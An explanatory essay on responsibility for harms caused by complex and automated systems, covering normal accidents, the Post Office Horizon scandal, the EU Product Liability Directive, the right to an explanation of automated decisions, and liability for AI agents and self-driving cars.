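In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents without one broken part to blame. He argued that they are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

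His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the pumps that supplied its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A control room light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

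A plant's designers can check every part and still miss a combination like this. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. The parts in most of these combinations never interact, but the designers have to know which ones do.

At Three Mile Island, several minor failures combined to cause an accident. Safety researchers later extended this idea to accidents in which nothing fails. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, collision-avoidance equipment worked as designed, telling the crew of one aircraft to climb and the crew of another to descend. An air traffic controller who could not see those instructions had told the first crew to descend. That crew followed the controller, the other followed the equipment, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

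Blame for disasters in complex systems is hard to assign because each contribution is small and may have been reasonable at the time. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them for organisational, political or economic reasons, contrary to the common view that such disasters are unforeseeable.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators cut back the cooling. The same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, with the same kind of valve, at a plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in writing, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After the Überlingen mid-air collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company, which had left one controller to run two workstations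 at night while colleagues did maintenance.

Several parties may therefore share the fault for a normal accident. Perrow himself concluded that people should abandon a technology if its accidents were both unavoidable and catastrophic, and he put nuclear power in that group.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the British Post Office scandal, courts blamed individuals for a computer system's errors. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran those branches had to cover any shortfall in the accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them itself. More than 900 were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to *Technology in disputes* (2025), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown.

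One of Horizon's faults came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A sub-postmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen froze, so she pressed Enter again. Horizon recorded the money four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use computer evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been working properly, or that any faults had not affected its output. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act set this requirement, which Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, summarised in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption, which the Ministry of Justice describes in *Use of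 evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Under it, a court assumes that a computer was working properly unless some evidence suggests that it was not.

In principle a defendant could rebut the presumption, but the evidence needed to do so was in Fujitsu's records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was accused of stealing £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for data that might show faults in Horizon, but judges refused. She went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. In a 2007 civil case, the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, to repay about £26,000 and pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000.

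The presumption also conflates the probability that an account is correct with the probability that a reported shortfall is real. A system that wrongly shows a shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000 would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year across 12,000 branches. If 30 real thefts a year also show up as shortfalls, nearly a third of the people under suspicion would be innocent. A court therefore learns almost nothing about a defendant's guilt from hearing that the system is right 99.99% of the time, because the defendant is there as a result of a reported shortfall.

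The presumption's contribution to the convictions is disputed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knew of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. The UK Government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption would not stop people misleading a court. The old rule gave little protection either. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the tills at a Marks & Spencer shop were working.

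But a presumption can affect a trial even if nobody cites it. If the prosecutor doesn't have to show that a system works, nobody has a routine reason to examine its error records, and a defendant who asks for them seems to be looking for an excuse. The presumption made it much easier for the Post Office to hide what it knew.

Horizon could also be explained. Its opacity came, in Burrell's terms, from secrecy, and disclosure removed it. When 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, it at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors. Using that log and other records, the High Court found in 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

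In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed nearly all the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, 2025). Some people died before they received compensation (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). In July 2026 the inquiry's chairman wrote that five more volumes, on how it all happened, were still "some months away" (Williams, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

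The presumption is still in force, even though the convictions have been quashed. The government's call for evidence on it closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. In March she proposed a different scheme, under which a court would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords he had the impression that the minister would deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, which would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament). He also read out the minister's comparison with France, where a party has to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, where a system must meet formal test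 protocols before anyone can rely on its output.

A requirement that prosecutors prove a computer system reliable would be harder to meet for learned components than for conventional software such as Horizon. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, supports the requirement because even experts may be unable to explain learned systems. A prosecutor could still offer error rates measured in similar cases. If nobody has measured them, the court has no good reason to trust the output.

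### Presumptions that favour the injured person

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

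A claimant may be unable to prove that an opaque product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Article 9 of the directive eases this by letting a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, protects trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

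Article 10 then lets the claimant rely on presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A broader presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

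A patient burned by a Therac-25 would probably win under these rules without anyone finding the fault, because a machine that delivers a hundred times the normal dose has obviously malfunctioned. The family of the patient whose tumour the scan-reading network missed would have a harder time. The network is known to miss 4% of tumours, so one miss is not an obvious malfunction and doesn't make a defect likely. The family would do better to ask for the manufacturer's test results by type of scanner. If the results showed that the network misses 30% of tumours on portable scans, and the manufacturer had not warned hospitals, the family would have a strong case.

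The disclosure duty covers only evidence the defendant has. A manufacturer that never tested portable scans separately has no results to hand over, so the family would have to rely on the broader presumption. Manufacturers may also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This defence could become the most contested part of the law for learned components. A manufacturer can't predict each mistake, but it can usually discover that the network makes too many mistakes of some kind.

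### The right to an explanation of a refusal

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone refused a loan by an automated system has to use data protection law instead. The EU's Court of Justice decided what that law requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the check had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy. EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to get the result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would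 not be enough, because she could not understand them. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender refuses a woman with an income of €2,000 a month, then reruns its model with higher incomes. If the model approves her at €2,300, the lender can tell her that her income was €300 a month too low.

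Such an answer can still mislead, because a lender can choose which facts to mention. The model might have approved her at €2,100 if she had also lived at her address for a year longer. The ruling concerned a firm that would not explain its system, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a firm is unable to. But the court gave no reason to excuse such a firm, and a firm that makes these decisions with a system it can't adequately explain risks breaking the law.

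### Compensation and finding the cause

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a customer's AI agent wiped the records of a company that had never dealt with the developer, that company could claim from the developer. The developer could not avoid liability simply by showing that it never intended this. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

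Rules like these let a victim collect money without an explanation, so nobody has to find one. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, took 20 months to publish its report.

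The NTSB's investigators found design decisions that engineers could change, and did not need to understand the network's weights to do so. The car's logs showed that it had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions and so failed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also made it wait a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms.

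Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Kroll and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight.

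Aviation separates accident investigation from legal liability. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and American law bars people from using the NTSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. This gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes from investigators. Victims still need a court for compensation, and the court can use the same physical evidence and recordings.

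Liability gives companies a reason to look for causes. If a fault in a scanner network leads to 20 claims a year of €500,000 each, its maker should be willing to spend up to €10 million a year to prevent them. But if prevention would cost €15 million a year, paying the victims is cheaper. A company that settles each claim confidentially may also keep others from noticing a pattern. Hospitals using the Therac-25 failed to notice one while its maker, AECL, told them it knew of no similar injuries.

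While the EU was negotiating the directive, industry groups including MedTech Europe objected that its presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. Companies will sometimes pay for harm their products did not cause. Suppose 100 people bring claims that nobody can prove or disprove, and each claim is 60% likely to be justified. The broader presumption could compensate all 100, including about 40 who should get nothing. Requiring full proof would compensate none, so about 60 would lose money they were owed. The choice depends on who can better bear the mistake, and a manufacturer can usually insure against it and spread the cost over its customers. Industry's concern about trade secrets is reasonable, though courts already have ways to keep evidence confidential. A more serious worry is that the cost of liability could keep a useful medical product off the market.

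Consumer groups wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof, and they complain that the directive still leaves victims too much to do. A claimant has to show that the claim is plausible before seeing any documents, and then pay experts to read them. The 555 sub-postmasters who sued the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but after the costs of the case they were left with about £12 million, a little over £20,000 each. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims of discrimination.

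Compensation can also come too late, or from the wrong people. Lord Beamish, another of the sub-postmasters' campaigners, told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself over Horizon (Parallel Parliament). By then the Post Office was also opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. The woman in that case had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. The police had not yet recommended charges against anyone at the Post Office and were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.
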